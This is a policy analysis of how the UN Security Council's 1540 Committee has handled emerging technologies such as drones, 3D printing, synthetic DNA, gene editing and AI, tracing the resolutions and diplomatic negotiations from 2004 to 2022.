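# How the UN Security Council's 1540 Committee Has Treated Emerging Technologies, Including AI and Synthetic Biology

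## What the 1540 Committee does and which technologies its rules cover

The United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which is binding, on 28 April 2004. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and their delivery systems, away from terrorists, smugglers, companies and anyone else acting without a government's authority. The 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, tracks how states carry out the resolution and connects states that need help with states that offer it. The Committee cannot impose sanctions.

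The resolution names no specific technologies except missiles and rockets. Commercial drones, 3D printers, synthesised DNA, gene editing and artificial intelligence have all become cheaper or far more capable since 2004. Whether the rules cover them depends mostly on two definitions in a footnote to the resolution.

### Why the Council acted

The main treaties on these weapons bind governments. According to *Counter-Terrorism* (2011), a briefing by the independent organisation Security Council Report, these treaties did not cover individuals and sub-state groups, and the Council wanted to close that gap before terrorists could exploit it. Pressure to act also grew after the exposure of the network that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had used to sell nuclear technology abroad.

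Rather than wait for a new treaty, which might have taken years, the Council used Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all members once it finds a threat to international peace. In *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the international lawyers Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) counted this as only the second time since 1945 that the Council had laid down such general rules. The first was its resolution on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. India objected that fifteen states were legislating for everyone and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan feared that Chapter VII might open the way to the use of force, and the United Kingdom answered that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. India's objection also applies to widening the resolution to cover new technologies, since the Council would be legislating again.

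### The three obligations

*Resolution 1540 (2004)* sets out states' core duties in its first three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 forbids states to give any form of support to non-State actors that try to obtain, make, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Paragraph 2 requires states to have laws that prohibit non-State actors from doing these things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them. Paragraph 3 requires states to account for and guard the weapons and means of delivery, police their borders, license exports and trans-shipment, and control the related financing and transport.

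The resolution defines a non-State actor as any person or organisation that does something within the resolution's scope without the "lawful authority" of a state. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that this includes an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without a permit. They add that paragraph 3 requires states to control the relevant goods whoever holds them, not only when non-State actors do.

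Paragraph 2 covers acts involving a weapon, whatever tool the offender uses. A person who makes a biological weapon breaks the law that this paragraph requires states to have, whether the pathogen came from a freezer or a DNA synthesiser. Most of the legal problems that new technologies cause arise under paragraph 3, which covers items and so requires somebody to decide which items count.

### The Committee, its experts and the matrix

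The Council first created the Committee for at most two years and asked states to report on their measures within six months. Only 59 states met the deadline. By April 2006, 129 had reported and 62 had not, according to the Committee's first report, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reprinted in *1540 Committee* (2008). To help the Committee read the reports, the UN Secretary-General appointed four experts at the start of 2005 and approved another four that spring. Today's Group of Experts has nine members at full strength. Council members now disagree about how freely the experts may act without the Committee's approval.

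The Committee and its experts also built the matrix, a table of the measures each state has in place. It has been in use since 2005 and at one time had 382 fields, according to Arms Control Today, a magazine on weapons policy. For most obligations, the matrix has one set of columns for the law and another for enforcement, each split into nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

According to the introductory notes in the matrix for the United States, which the 1540 Committee (2020) approved that December, an "X" in a field means only that the Committee considers the state to have taken the required steps, or to have cited a specific law or practice as evidence. A question mark means that the references may be incomplete or irrelevant, and a blank means that there is too little information. The notes add that the matrix does not measure compliance. For example, it can show that a country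 has a law on sending controlled designs by email, but not whether anyone checks the emails.

The Committee also conducts periodic comprehensive reviews of how states are implementing the resolution and whether the Committee's own mandate needs changing. Each review includes open consultations, where other UN members and organisations give their views and civil society takes part informally. The next review is due by the end of November 2027.

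### The two definitions

"Means of delivery" are "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" that can deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon and are "specially designed" for that purpose. This excludes a crop-dusting plane with a pilot, whatever it carries, because it is not an unmanned system.

The second definition, of "related materials", is broader and less precise. It takes in materials, equipment and technology that fall under "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or that a state has put on its own control list, provided they could be used for the design, development, production or use of the weapons and their means of delivery. An item can qualify even if nobody designed it for a weapon. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read the definition as including dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

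Many things could be useful to a weapons programme, so the lists largely determine which ones the resolution covers. The definition can keep up with science because a government that adds a machine to its control list brings it within the definition without a Security Council vote. But the footnote leaves open which arrangements are "relevant" and whether one state's list binds another. Pakistan told the Council in 2004 that states outside closed supplier groups could not automatically be bound by those groups' lists. It was referring to groups such as the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Paragraph 6 does little to settle these questions. It recognises that national lists are useful and calls on states to develop them "when necessary", which is weaker than the "shall" of paragraph 3.

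Coverage can therefore differ between countries and depends on how quickly the list-makers act. SIPRI (2019), the Stockholm peace research institute, found no exact criteria for assessing emerging technologies or deciding how export controls should deal with them.

### A commercial drone

Governments worry that a cheap drone could carry a chemical or biological agent over the fences and guards that would stop a person on foot. Such a drone is unmanned and may well be capable of delivering the agent, but it does not meet the "specially designed" requirement because its maker built it to take photographs or spray fields.

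The negotiators chose this result. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst recount that earlier drafts covered systems *intended* for delivering the weapons, so an ordinary drone could have counted as a means of delivery because of what its buyer planned to do with it. The final phrase comes from export-control practice, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expected it to protect legitimate trade in missiles and drones.

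Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst think that the phrase "specially designed" covers systems specially designed, manufactured or modified for such use, which would include a shop-bought drone that someone has rebuilt to release a toxic agent. That reading is sensible, but the Council did not include the word "modified". The British export order that they cite for comparison uses "specially designed or modified", which suggests that lawyers who want to cover conversions usually mention them explicitly. Pakistan asked at the time who would judge what a system was designed for, which the resolution does not specify.

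The gap is smaller than it looks because paragraph 2 already requires states to outlaw the use of a chemical weapon, whatever carries it. A drone can also count as related material if it is on a control list. In the US matrix, the entry on whether export controls include means of delivery cites the Missile Technology Control Regime's list. But that regime concentrates on long range and heavy payloads, and most consumer drones fall well below its thresholds.

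### A 3D printer and its design file

With additive manufacturing (3D printing), a group could make a controlled part itself instead of importing it. It could receive the design from abroad by email, leaving customs officers no shipment to inspect. *New technologies and AI* (Punzi, 2024), an essay on the future of resolution 1540, lists 3D printing with computer-controlled machine tools and synthetic biology as technologies that may make weapons components easier to produce.

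Only the definition of "related materials" can cover a printer, since a printer is not an unmanned delivery system. SIPRI notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, lists production technologies. A specialised industrial printer may therefore be related material if a list describes it, though a school workshop's printer almost certainly is not.

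The definition includes "technology", and export-control law commonly treats know-how as a controlled item in its own right. *Intangible technology controls in the academic world* (Clevestig, 2014), presented by Peter Clevestig of SIPRI at an event on resolution 1540 in Delhi, sets out the usual rule that technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item is controlled, even if it would also work for an unlisted one. A file for a listed missile component therefore needs an export licence, although the printer that reads it may not.

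The matrix has a row for this, headed "Intangible technology transfers", so the Committee does track the passing on of know-how under paragraph 3. The United States has an "X" there for all three kinds of weapon, in both law and enforcement. Including the row doesn't make these transfers easier to detect, and control lists commonly exempt information that is already public, so a design that someone has posted openly may not be controlled at all.

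### Synthesised DNA and the machine that makes it

Getting a dangerous pathogen has traditionally required a sample from nature or a laboratory. DNA synthesis could remove that requirement, because a customer can order genetic material from a company or make it on a benchtop machine. The US government gave this as its reason for issuing guidance in 2010 on how suppliers should screen orders. The American matrix mentions the guidance.

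Of the five technologies, synthetic biology fits the definitions best. The Biological Weapons Convention covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a pathogen grown from synthesised DNA has the same status as a natural one. The control lists cover some genetic material as well as whole organisms. The University of Alabama's *Export-Controlled Biological Materials and Chemicals*, a guide for the university's own researchers, says they need an export licence for "genetic elements" associated with pathogenicity, including genomes and plasmids. After Australia Group decisions in 2017, the United States also added certain nucleic acid synthesisers and assemblers to its export controls.

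A state that follows these lists must therefore treat both the DNA and the machine as related materials. Pakistan's objection still applies to a state that does not follow them. Export licences also do not cover domestic orders. Paragraph 3 does apply within a country, and requires states to account for and secure related materials in production, use, storage and transport, but it lets them decide how. The resolution does not mention screening customers or sequences. The American scheme in the matrix is guidance for companies, and the Committee recorded it under outreach to industry.

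### Gene-editing tools

Gene editing means changing an organism's DNA at a chosen place, usually with an enzyme and a short molecule that guides it there. Somebody could use it to make an existing microbe more harmful. But researchers routinely use the same supplies to study disease and breed crops, so a rule covering all of them would restrict much of modern biology.

The lists avoid this by controlling the product. The United States, again following the Australia Group, has clarified that the genetically modified organisms on its control list include those whose sequences someone has created or altered by deliberate molecular manipulation. An edited pathogen can be related material even if the editing kit is not, unless a state chooses to list the kit. This approach is workable for border control but less helpful against a person who edits a microbe at home. Paragraph 2 applies in that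 case, but the police would first have to learn of the attempt.

The 2020 matrix has no row for genetic engineering, synthetic biology, 3D printing or AI. In the US entries, material on genetic engineering and synthetic biology appears under broader headings. Federal guidelines on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids are listed among the measures to account for biological materials, and policies on risky life-science research are listed under licensing. A 2019 law that called for a high-level meeting on genomic engineering and national security is listed under work with the public. The matrix can therefore record a government's rules on gene editing, but it has no row that would be left blank if a government had none.

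### An AI model

The main concern about AI is that a model could give a person of modest skill the expert help that a weapons project would otherwise need. Punzi cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in late 2023, which listed AI-assisted creation of weapons of mass destruction as one of four risks to track. At the time, OpenAI rated this risk low, reasoning that its models provided roughly the same information as a search engine. That rating applied to its 2023 models, and the company expected to revise it as the models improved.

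Punzi argues that AI systems can count as means of delivery if they are autonomous and their makers designed them to deliver weapons of mass destruction. This is correct under the resolution's text, but it covers very little. An autonomous aircraft built to spread a biological agent is an unmanned system specially designed for that purpose. It would still be one if a person steered it by radio, so the AI doesn't change its legal status. A general-purpose chatbot does not qualify, and neither does navigation software written for parcel delivery. It is doubtful that software alone qualifies, even if it was written for a weapon, because "other unmanned systems" follows "missiles, rockets" and most naturally means things that fly or travel.

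Punzi's second claim is that dual-use technologies "seem to be excluded" from the resolution because its provisions concern applications with the specific purpose of proliferation. This fairly describes the rules on means of delivery but overlooks those on related materials, which apply to any item that is covered by a treaty, arrangement or list and could be used for a weapon. Punzi also discusses generative AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction in itself, through propaganda and disinformation, but the resolution covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

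An AI model could be related material if a control list named it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers that a model learns in training, to its export control list, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. While the entry stood, one could reasonably argue that those weights met the definition, at least for the United States. Without such an entry, a general-purpose model falls outside the definition, but a particular answer might fall within it. If a model gave a user abroad the technology "required" to produce a listed item, the ordinary rule on intangible transfers could apply to the answer. The resolution does not address whether the exporter would then be the company or the person who typed the question.

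Many countries have a catch-all clause, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that they may go to a weapons programme. The matrix has a row for these clauses. A catch-all could apply to a drone, a printer or a model, but it depends on knowledge of the buyer's purpose, which a company with millions of anonymous users will seldom have. It also goes further than the footnote, which is limited to items that treaties, arrangements or lists already cover. Punzi's proposal to bring AI expressly into the resolution would therefore fill a gap, though a narrower one than she describes.

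### The texts before 2016

Over the next seven years, the Council extended the Committee's mandate three times, by two years in resolution 1673 (2006), three years in resolution 1810 (2008) and ten years in resolution 1977 (2011). The first two resolutions focus on late reports, assistance and outreach, and neither refers to new technology as a risk. Resolution 1810 also asked the Committee to consider a comprehensive review, which led to an open meeting with broad participation in 2009. Punzi, who searched the series of resolutions for wording on scientific change, traces the Council's concern about rapid advances to resolution 2325 (2016) and cites nothing earlier.

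Sergio Duarte, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, had raised the matter earlier. In his October 2008 foreword to UNODA's collection of 1540 documents, he wrote that scientific and technological advances, together with growing trade, had made it easier for non-State actors to acquire and traffic in dual-use items. He added that the Council had adopted resolution 1540 after the international community recognised these dangers. The resolution's preamble gives different reasons, namely terrorism and illicit trafficking, and mentions technology only in stating that non-proliferation should not hamper its peaceful use.

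## 2016 to 2021: rapid scientific change enters the Committee's mandate

Duarte's concern reached a Council resolution in December 2016, at the end of the Committee's second comprehensive review. Spain chaired the Committee and led the review, which took almost two years. In a background paper for that June's open consultations, the 1540 Committee (2016) named two developments that affected the risk of proliferation. The first was the changing activities of terrorist groups, which the Committee described in some detail, noting that Islamic State (ISIL) held large areas of territory, had money and was recruiting people with useful skills. The second was rapid advances in science, technology and international commerce. The Committee said only that these advances brought benefits and risks of misuse, and that states must address the risks. It did not name a technology.

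According to the paper, the Committee had recorded control lists for nuclear items in 94 of 193 states, for chemical items in 108 and for biological items in 77. Most states therefore had no recorded biological list on which a DNA synthesiser could appear. The Committee had also recorded a specific ban on non-State actors possessing biological weapons in only 116 states.

### The June consultations

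At the consultations, the US ambassador, Samantha Power, said that synthetic biology posed proliferation risks. According to the 1540 Committee's *Summary record of the 69th meeting* (2016), she added that drones able to deliver biological, chemical and radiological materials were increasingly available. She wanted the Committee to analyse trends and threats with help from other bodies, and to give more attention to means of delivery. The United Kingdom named drones and 3D printing as part of the evolving terrorist threat. New Zealand was worried about open-source platforms that spread technical know-how.

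Spain had the most ambitious plan. It wanted the review to produce recommendations on how to respond to scientific and commercial change, and eventually a new Council resolution. It also wanted universities to play a greater role because of intangible technology transfers.

Russia's delegate, Mr Mashkov, said the review should improve how states carried out resolution 1540 without changing it or developing it through further resolutions. He objected to proposals that would oblige states to maintain and regularly update control lists, arguing that new duties were premature when most countries had not fulfilled the existing ones. He also objected to terms not in the 2004 text, such as "biological security". China warned against bringing in complicated matters beyond the resolution's scope and defended countries' right to use scientific advances for peaceful purposes.

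Russia's point about existing duties fits the Committee's own data. But if updating the lists stays optional, coverage of new technology does too.

### The August debate

Malaysia, which held the Council presidency in August 2016, organised a day-long debate on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *7758th meeting* (2016), contains an early reference to AI in this setting. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon listed AI with information technology, 3D printing and synthetic biology, and said that the link between these technologies and weapons of mass destruction "needs close examination and action". The first step he proposed, however, concerned the peaceful use of cyberspace.

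Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, gave the fullest account of the technologies. He discussed five risks: drones, 3D printing, the dark web (a part of the internet that hides its users' identities), cyberattacks on facilities that hold dangerous materials, and gene editing. He mentioned AI only in a list of breakthroughs since 2004.

Koblentz pointed out that Hamas, Hizbullah and Islamic State already flew drones, and that unidentified drones had flown over reactors in France and Belgium in 2014. He thought commercial models were unlikely to carry a nuclear weapon. But their low, slow flight suits them to spreading chemical or biological agents over civilians, which may require only a small payload.

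He worried about 3D printing because it automates much of the skill in making a part. Amateurs had printed plastic handguns, and scientists had printed micro-reactors that could make small amounts of chemicals. The "build file" that tells a printer what to make is smaller than a typical television episode, so it is easy to email. He described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as cheaper, more precise and more reliable than earlier methods, and cited a warning from the US Director of National Intelligence about its misuse.

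Koblentz argued that the technologies make resolution 1540 harder to carry out because they have both civilian and harmful uses, spread quickly across borders, depend partly on digital files and need less expertise than older methods. Hobbyists also develop some of them in online communities. He asked the Council to update the resolution to account for these features. His strongest evidence was on access. He showed that armed groups had drones and amateurs had capable printers, but he gave no case of a non-State actor using a printer or gene editing to make a weapon of mass destruction. He also described benefits, such as drones that detect dangerous materials and data analysis that improves export controls.

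Other speakers made more specific requests:

- Malaysia asked the Committee to "regularly review" scientific, technological and commercial advances that affect the controls under resolution 1540.
- Japan wanted the Council to require national control lists. It argued that clear definitions of restricted items would make the obligations easier to carry out.
- Spain asked for more thought about drones, because in its view export-control groups such as the Missile Technology Control Regime did not cover them, according to the United Nations' *States Must Urgently Refocus on Eliminating Nuclear Arms*, a summary of the debate.

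Egypt called 3D printing, the dark net, genetic modification and drones potentially deadly, and said the main concern was what to do if terrorists obtained them. It did not propose specific controls on any of them.

Russia again said that the Committee's mandate needed no radical changes. It preferred a separate treaty against chemical and biological terrorism. The United States rejected that proposal because it saw no legal gap for a treaty to fill. Iran, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, cautioned the Council against continuing to define what laws states must have. It also warned that measures against terrorism must not become a pretext for restricting exports to developing countries. Angola questioned the debate's priorities, saying that small arms were "the real weapons of mass destruction" in Africa's conflicts.

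### Agreeing on the report

The Committee began discussing a draft report on 27 September and needed more than two months to agree on it. Members disagreed over how to refer to new threats, among other issues, according to Security Council Report's *Open Debate and Adoption of Resolution on the 1540 Comprehensive Review* (2016). Russia appeared especially active in trying to weaken the text, while Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted stronger measures. The members settled on fairly general recommendations. In the final report, the Committee noted that rapid advances in technology had the potential to be misused and that states needed to pay constant attention to them.

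Spain circulated a concept note for the December debate, at which the Council was due to adopt a resolution. According to Security Council Report, the note drew attention to new infectious agents that could be used as weapons and to rapid advances in science and technology. It suggested that the Council consider how to better monitor implementation and analyze proliferation risks. The resolution was easier to negotiate than the report, largely because the drafters reused wording that the Committee had already agreed on.

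### What resolution 2325 asks for

The Council unanimously adopted resolution 2325 on 15 December 2016. In the preamble, it expressed concern that non-State actors could use rapid advances in science, technology and international commerce to acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A preamble explains why the Council is acting and creates no duties, but governments can cite it when interpreting the paragraphs that follow.

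The Council then called on states to take the changing risk of proliferation and rapid advances in science and technology into account when they implement resolution 1540. "Calls upon" is weaker than "decides that all States shall", which the Council used for the three core obligations in 2004. Because states are asked only to take these advances into account, a government could consider whether to control DNA synthesisers, decide against it and still have done what the Council asked. The clause still has some value because paragraph 3 of resolution 1540 already requires *effective* controls, and a state that has never revisited its controls would find it harder to argue that they remain effective.

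In a separate clause, the Council requested the Committee to "take note" of these developments in its work "where relevant". "Requests" is the Council's usual word for giving instructions to its own committees, but this instruction requires little. The Committee can take note of a technology without studying it, reporting on it or advising states about it, and "where relevant" lets the Committee decide when to do even that. The Committee works by a no-objection procedure, under which a single member can stop a proposal, so one government could block a discussion of 3D printing by calling it irrelevant. But a member that wants such a discussion can now cite the mandate, which makes it harder for others to claim that technology is outside the Committee's remit.

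The Council also repeated its assurance from 2004 that preventing proliferation should not hamper international cooperation for peaceful purposes. That assurance matters most for technologies such as gene editing, which have far more legitimate users than dangerous ones. In the December debate, Brazil opposed restrictions on access to technology for peaceful purposes, and South Africa opposed unwarranted restrictions, particularly for developing countries.

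Resolution 2325 does not name drones, 3D printing, synthetic biology, gene editing or AI. Its general wording can cover inventions that nobody foresaw, and it allowed governments that disagreed about particular technologies to vote for the same text. But neither states nor the Committee can tell from it which technologies to look at first.

Some of the resolution's other clauses could affect these technologies more directly. The Council encouraged states to control access to intangible transfers of technology, which could include design files for 3D printers. It called on states without effective control lists to start developing them "at the earliest opportunity", though Japan had wanted to make this a requirement. It also encouraged the Committee to work with industry and academia, where most developers and sellers of these technologies work. Security Council Report considered that provision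 significant and noted that it had been contentious.

The United States initially proposed that the Committee consider recommending new obligations, including that states criminalise the activities covered by resolution 1540. In the final text, the Council asked the Committee to discuss how best to enforce paragraph 2, which requires states to prohibit these activities.

### Reactions in December

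In the Council's debate on the day of the vote, Malaysia said it was pleased that the resolution took account of calls for the Committee to review scientific advances, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016), Calling for Framework to Keep Terrorists* (2016). In August, Malaysia had asked for regular reviews, but the Council only told the Committee to take note of such advances. The United Kingdom welcomed the attention to new technologies but regretted that the Committee had not gained more tools for helping states. New Zealand was also disappointed, mainly because some members had refused to let the Committee take the initiative in offering help.

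Kim Won-soo, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, suggested that the Committee use its new mandate to hold an open meeting on emerging technologies that could be adapted as means of delivery, and to talk to industry about self-regulation. His wording covers converted commercial drones, which the phrase "specially designed" in resolution 1540 may not. Venezuela said drones could disperse chemical or biological agents and violate states' sovereignty. Kazakhstan recalled its president's proposal for a register of scientific developments related to weapons of mass destruction.

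Brian Finlay, then head of the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, told the Council that the Committee's nine experts were overwhelmed and could not keep pace with the changing risks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, has a Scientific Advisory Board to help it keep up with science. The OPCW's director general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the same meeting that the board recommends ways to reduce the risks from scientific advances. Resolution 2325 did not give the Committee a comparable board.

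Australia pointed to a gap on the biological side. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had just held a conference and failed to agree on a programme of meetings that would have included reviews of new science. The Committee could therefore expect less help from that treaty in following synthetic biology and gene editing.

### What the Committee's records show

The Committee revised its matrix in 2017, soon after the Council had asked it to take note of scientific change, but the 2020 US matrix still had no rows for synthetic biology, 3D printing or AI. This is fairly good evidence that the new mandate did not change what the Committee systematically recorded, though its experts may still have discussed these technologies with governments.

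By the next comprehensive review, the Committee had recorded 61% of the possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and 50% for biological weapons. The share was lowest for biological weapons, the area where DNA synthesis and gene editing matter most. A country with no rules on securing pathogens is unlikely to have good rules on making them from ordered DNA, so the low share is evidence of a weakness.

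The percentages drawn from the 1540 Committee's matrices don't measure how well states have adapted to new technology, because a law from 1995 and a law that covers synthesised genomes can both earn the same "X". The percentages also depend on how thoroughly the experts search. In its 2016 background paper, the Committee said that the experts increasingly had to rely on official information from outside states' reports, so a rise in recorded measures may partly reflect better searching. The 2017 revision of the matrix also makes comparisons with earlier years harder, since changing the fields can change the percentages even if no country changes its laws.

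The outreach figures are more relevant to the Council's request to involve industry and academia. The Committee counted 249 outreach events between April 2016 and April 2022, of which 15 reached academia and 17 reached industry, so at most about 13% reached either group. Outreach also slowed overall, from 343 events in the five years to April 2016, or about 69 a year, to about 42 a year in the following six. The pandemic probably explains part of the fall, because it stopped most travel from early 2020.

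Judging by these numbers, contact with the people who build and use new technologies seems to have remained a small part of the Committee's work. However, the numbers don't include what was discussed at each event. An event for industry might deal only with shipping paperwork, while a workshop for customs officers might spend a day on design files and drones. The numbers also count every event equally, though one meeting about a specific technology could inform the Committee more than several general briefings. Before 2016, for example, a university convened a meeting on intangible technology transfers that the Committee considered an important contribution to its work.

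## 2022: disagreement over how to refer to emerging technologies

The Committee was due to complete its next comprehensive review before its mandate expired in April 2021. It planned open consultations for June 2020, then postponed them because of the pandemic. According to Security Council Report's November 2022 forecast, *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)*, the Council extended the mandate twice so that the Committee could finish the review, first until the end of February 2022 and then until 30 November 2022.

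Russia criticised the February extension. It had wanted the Council to negotiate a long-term mandate immediately and hold the full review later, according to the Council's record of that day's meeting. The Council still held the review first, so governments worried about new technology could raise their concerns before the Council fixed the mandate for another decade.

### The spring meetings

Mexico chaired the Committee and led the review. According to the United Nations' summary of a Council briefing on 14 March, Mexico's representative described the main themes as how far states had implemented resolution 1540, how the Committee matched requests for help with offers, its cooperation with other organisations, and outreach. None of these themes is about technology, but some members, including China and the United Arab Emirates, brought up drones, synthetic biology or AI. China did so although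 in 2016 it had warned the Committee against taking on complicated matters beyond the resolution's scope. According to the UAE Mission to the UN, the Emirates also wanted the review to address gaps that governments had identified, and asked the Committee to arrange open consultations urgently.

The Committee began considering its conclusions before those consultations. It reviewed the implementation of selected paragraphs of resolution 2325 on 10 May and met on 12 May to consider what the final report should contain, according to the 1540 Committee's *Quarterly Message from the Chair* (2022).

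The open consultations ran from 31 May to 2 June. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, opened them by urging the Committee to focus on threats from emerging technologies. She named AI, 3D printing, and biological and chemical technologies, and said such technologies "lower the barrier" for non-State actors seeking the materials and manufacturing techniques for weapons of mass destruction. She also warned about convergence, meaning that technologies can do more together than separately. For example, someone might use AI software to plan a chemical process and a 3D printer to make the small reactor for it.

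*Statement by Stephanie Norlock*, delivered for the International Federation of Biosafety Associations, also opens with the pace of science. The national positions that Security Council Report quotes from the consultations were on other subjects. The United States wanted more freedom for the Group of Experts. The United Kingdom wanted a definition of proliferation financing, meaning the funding of non-State actors' work on these weapons, and Mexico wanted a more detailed study of it.

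### Negotiating the review report

Committee members met on 5 July to discuss what they had heard. After considering a first draft of the report, they needed more than two months of intense negotiations to agree on a final version, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), an account of the mandate renewal. They finished on 29 November. Mexico had been circulating drafts of the new mandate since 14 November, so members were working on the mandate before they had agreed on the review that was supposed to inform it.

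Members disagreed about how to refer to new and emerging technologies, as well as about proliferation financing, gender, the role of the experts, and how closely the Committee should work with the Council's counter-terrorism bodies. Russia sent an official from Moscow and seems to have been particularly active in trying to weaken the text. Like Russia, China opposed major changes to how the Committee worked, while Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States pushed for more substantive measures.

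Security Council Report describes the final recommendations as fairly general and attributes this to the need for compromise. It does not quote the agreed wording on technology or identify the terms that Russia opposed. In 2016, Russia's delegate had objected to expressions that do not appear in resolution 1540, such as "biological security". Russia may have objected to "synthetic biology" and "artificial intelligence" on the same grounds, but this is a guess. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, later praised the report as factual and balanced. Russia had worked to weaken the text, so his approval suggests that little of what it opposed had survived.

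### Resolution 2663

The Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2663 (2022)* on 30 November, extending the mandate of the Committee and its experts until 30 November 2032. On technology, the Council mostly reused its 2016 language. It again called on states to "take into account" advances in science and technology when they implement resolution 1540. It also repeated that the Committee should take note of how these advances affect the "evolving nature of the risks of proliferation" (Davenport, 2023, *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*).

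The Council used the same verbs as in resolution 2325, so it asked no more of states or the Committee than before. It again named no technology, even though Nakamitsu had given it a list six months earlier. It also did not create a scientific advisory board like the one for the chemical weapons treaty.

Russia's position was probably not the only reason for this. On 29 November, Russia proposed a competing draft that renewed the mandate without substantively changing the tasks in resolution 2325 (2016). Those tasks included taking note of scientific advances, so even the Russian draft would have kept the Committee's existing mandate on technology. All fifteen members could accept the 2016 wording. The governments that wanted a more ambitious resolution spent the last days of the negotiations on other matters, mainly the Group of Experts.

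### Who directs the experts

The Group of Experts needs the Committee's approval, under the no-objection procedure, before it acts on a proposal. Many Council members thought this made the experts less efficient and effective. The United States said at the open consultations that the experts should be able to work "without having to seek individual approval for each and every action". It added that no other subsidiary body of the Council operated under such "self-defeating constraints".

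Russia wanted the reverse. It had long argued that the experts must act under the Committee's strict direction, and in February it warned against the Committee becoming "an invigilator, controller or judge". It also opposed giving the experts functions that would let them interfere in states' internal affairs. Russia said that the resolution depended on a "unique spirit of cooperation", which the Council had to preserve if governments were to keep a positive attitude towards the resolution. This argument has some merit, because the Committee cannot punish a government for failing to report and relies heavily on what governments choose to tell it. Some might tell it less if they saw the experts as inspectors. But the argument applies better to the experts' assessments of individual countries than to general research on, say, benchtop DNA synthesisers, which need not judge any government.

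Both camps said they wanted a clearer description of the experts' role. Mexico tried to provide one in an annex to the draft resolution. Albania, Ireland, Norway, France, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the annex. China, India and Russia preferred to settle the question inside the Committee by reviewing its internal documents.

Mexico revised its draft three times and on 28 November placed a fourth version under silence procedure, under which a text is agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. Russia objected to the annex and to a paragraph on women's participation in the Committee's work. The Council postponed the vote by a day. Mexico replaced the annex with an instruction to the Committee to review its internal guidelines on the experts by 30 April 2023. It also softened the paragraph on women's participation and later moved it to the preamble. Russia then withdrew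 its own draft and co-sponsored Mexico's.

This dispute affects the Committee's work on emerging technologies because the experts are most likely to follow them for the Committee. If DNA synthesis companies invited an expert to a meeting on how they screen customers, one member could block the visit by objecting to the expense, the host or the precedent, without arguing that the subject was outside the mandate. With the annex, the experts might have been able to accept such an invitation themselves, depending on its terms. A sentence naming synthetic biology would have given them a better argument for going, but they would still have needed permission.

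The procedure also makes it hard to tell why the Committee has been silent on a technology. The experts may not have proposed any work on it, or a member may have objected to a proposal.

### What governments said after the vote

Eleven of the fifteen members spoke after the vote, and several mentioned science and technology. India described the risk most directly, saying that new and emerging technologies were increasing access to weapons. It welcomed the new mandate's "focus" on such challenges, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022), a summary of the meeting. However, the Council had carried over the relevant clauses from 2016. Ireland listed advances in science and commerce among the key challenges, along with proliferation financing and means of delivery. Norway repeated the resolution's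 language on rapid advances. Ghana said that the changing nature of science made full implementation a long-term task, and suggested periodic open briefings where governments could share experience.

China wanted the Committee to address evolving risks but keep to the core purpose of its mandate and respect states' leading role in setting priorities. It said developing countries had a right to the peaceful use of technologies and the Committee should help protect that right.

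The complaints were about other parts of the text. The United Kingdom regretted that one member's resistance had kept the mandate from doing more to support implementation, including on proliferation financing. The United States was disappointed that one member had blocked efforts to make the Committee more efficient, and spoke of "recalcitrance and cynicism" among Committee members. Albania regretted that members had not agreed on proposed improvements. In the United Nations' summary, no speaker complains that the technology clauses are too vague or mentions AI, drones, 3D printing or synthetic biology by name.

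### Naming technologies or keeping the wording general

In public statements, governments discussed risks, peaceful uses and the limits of the mandate, but they did not debate whether a resolution should list technologies. Most of the arguments on that question therefore have to be inferred.

Nakamitsu came closest to making the case for naming technologies when she told the Committee which ones worried her. She did not spell out the practical uses of a list. An official rewriting a small country's export rules may have no scientific staff, and a list would show them where to start. A list would also make inaction easier to see. If the Council had told the Committee to follow gene editing, other governments could ask each year what it had done. Under the present wording, the Committee can answer that it took note of scientific advances generally.

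Recent history gives some support to the argument that general wording would outlast a closed list of technologies. A resolution based on Gregory Koblentz's 2016 briefing, which mentioned AI only in passing, could easily have left AI out. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day the Council adopted resolution 2663, and few diplomats drafting a list that month would have thought to describe general-purpose chatbots. The argument is weaker against an open list, because the Council could have kept the general clause and added "including" before a few examples, which would have left room for later inventions.

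However, an open list would not fully address Nakamitsu's point about convergence. Governments tend to assign drones to aviation officials and pathogens to health officials. A list arranged by technology could reinforce that habit, and combinations of technologies might then go unexamined.

The need for consensus is a more serious obstacle. The Council can adopt a resolution over some members' objections if no permanent member votes against it, but the Committee's report needed every member's agreement. Mexico said after the vote that it had looked for formulas that members with different positions could agree on. It was describing the resolution as a whole, but general wording on technology had served the same purpose in 2016.

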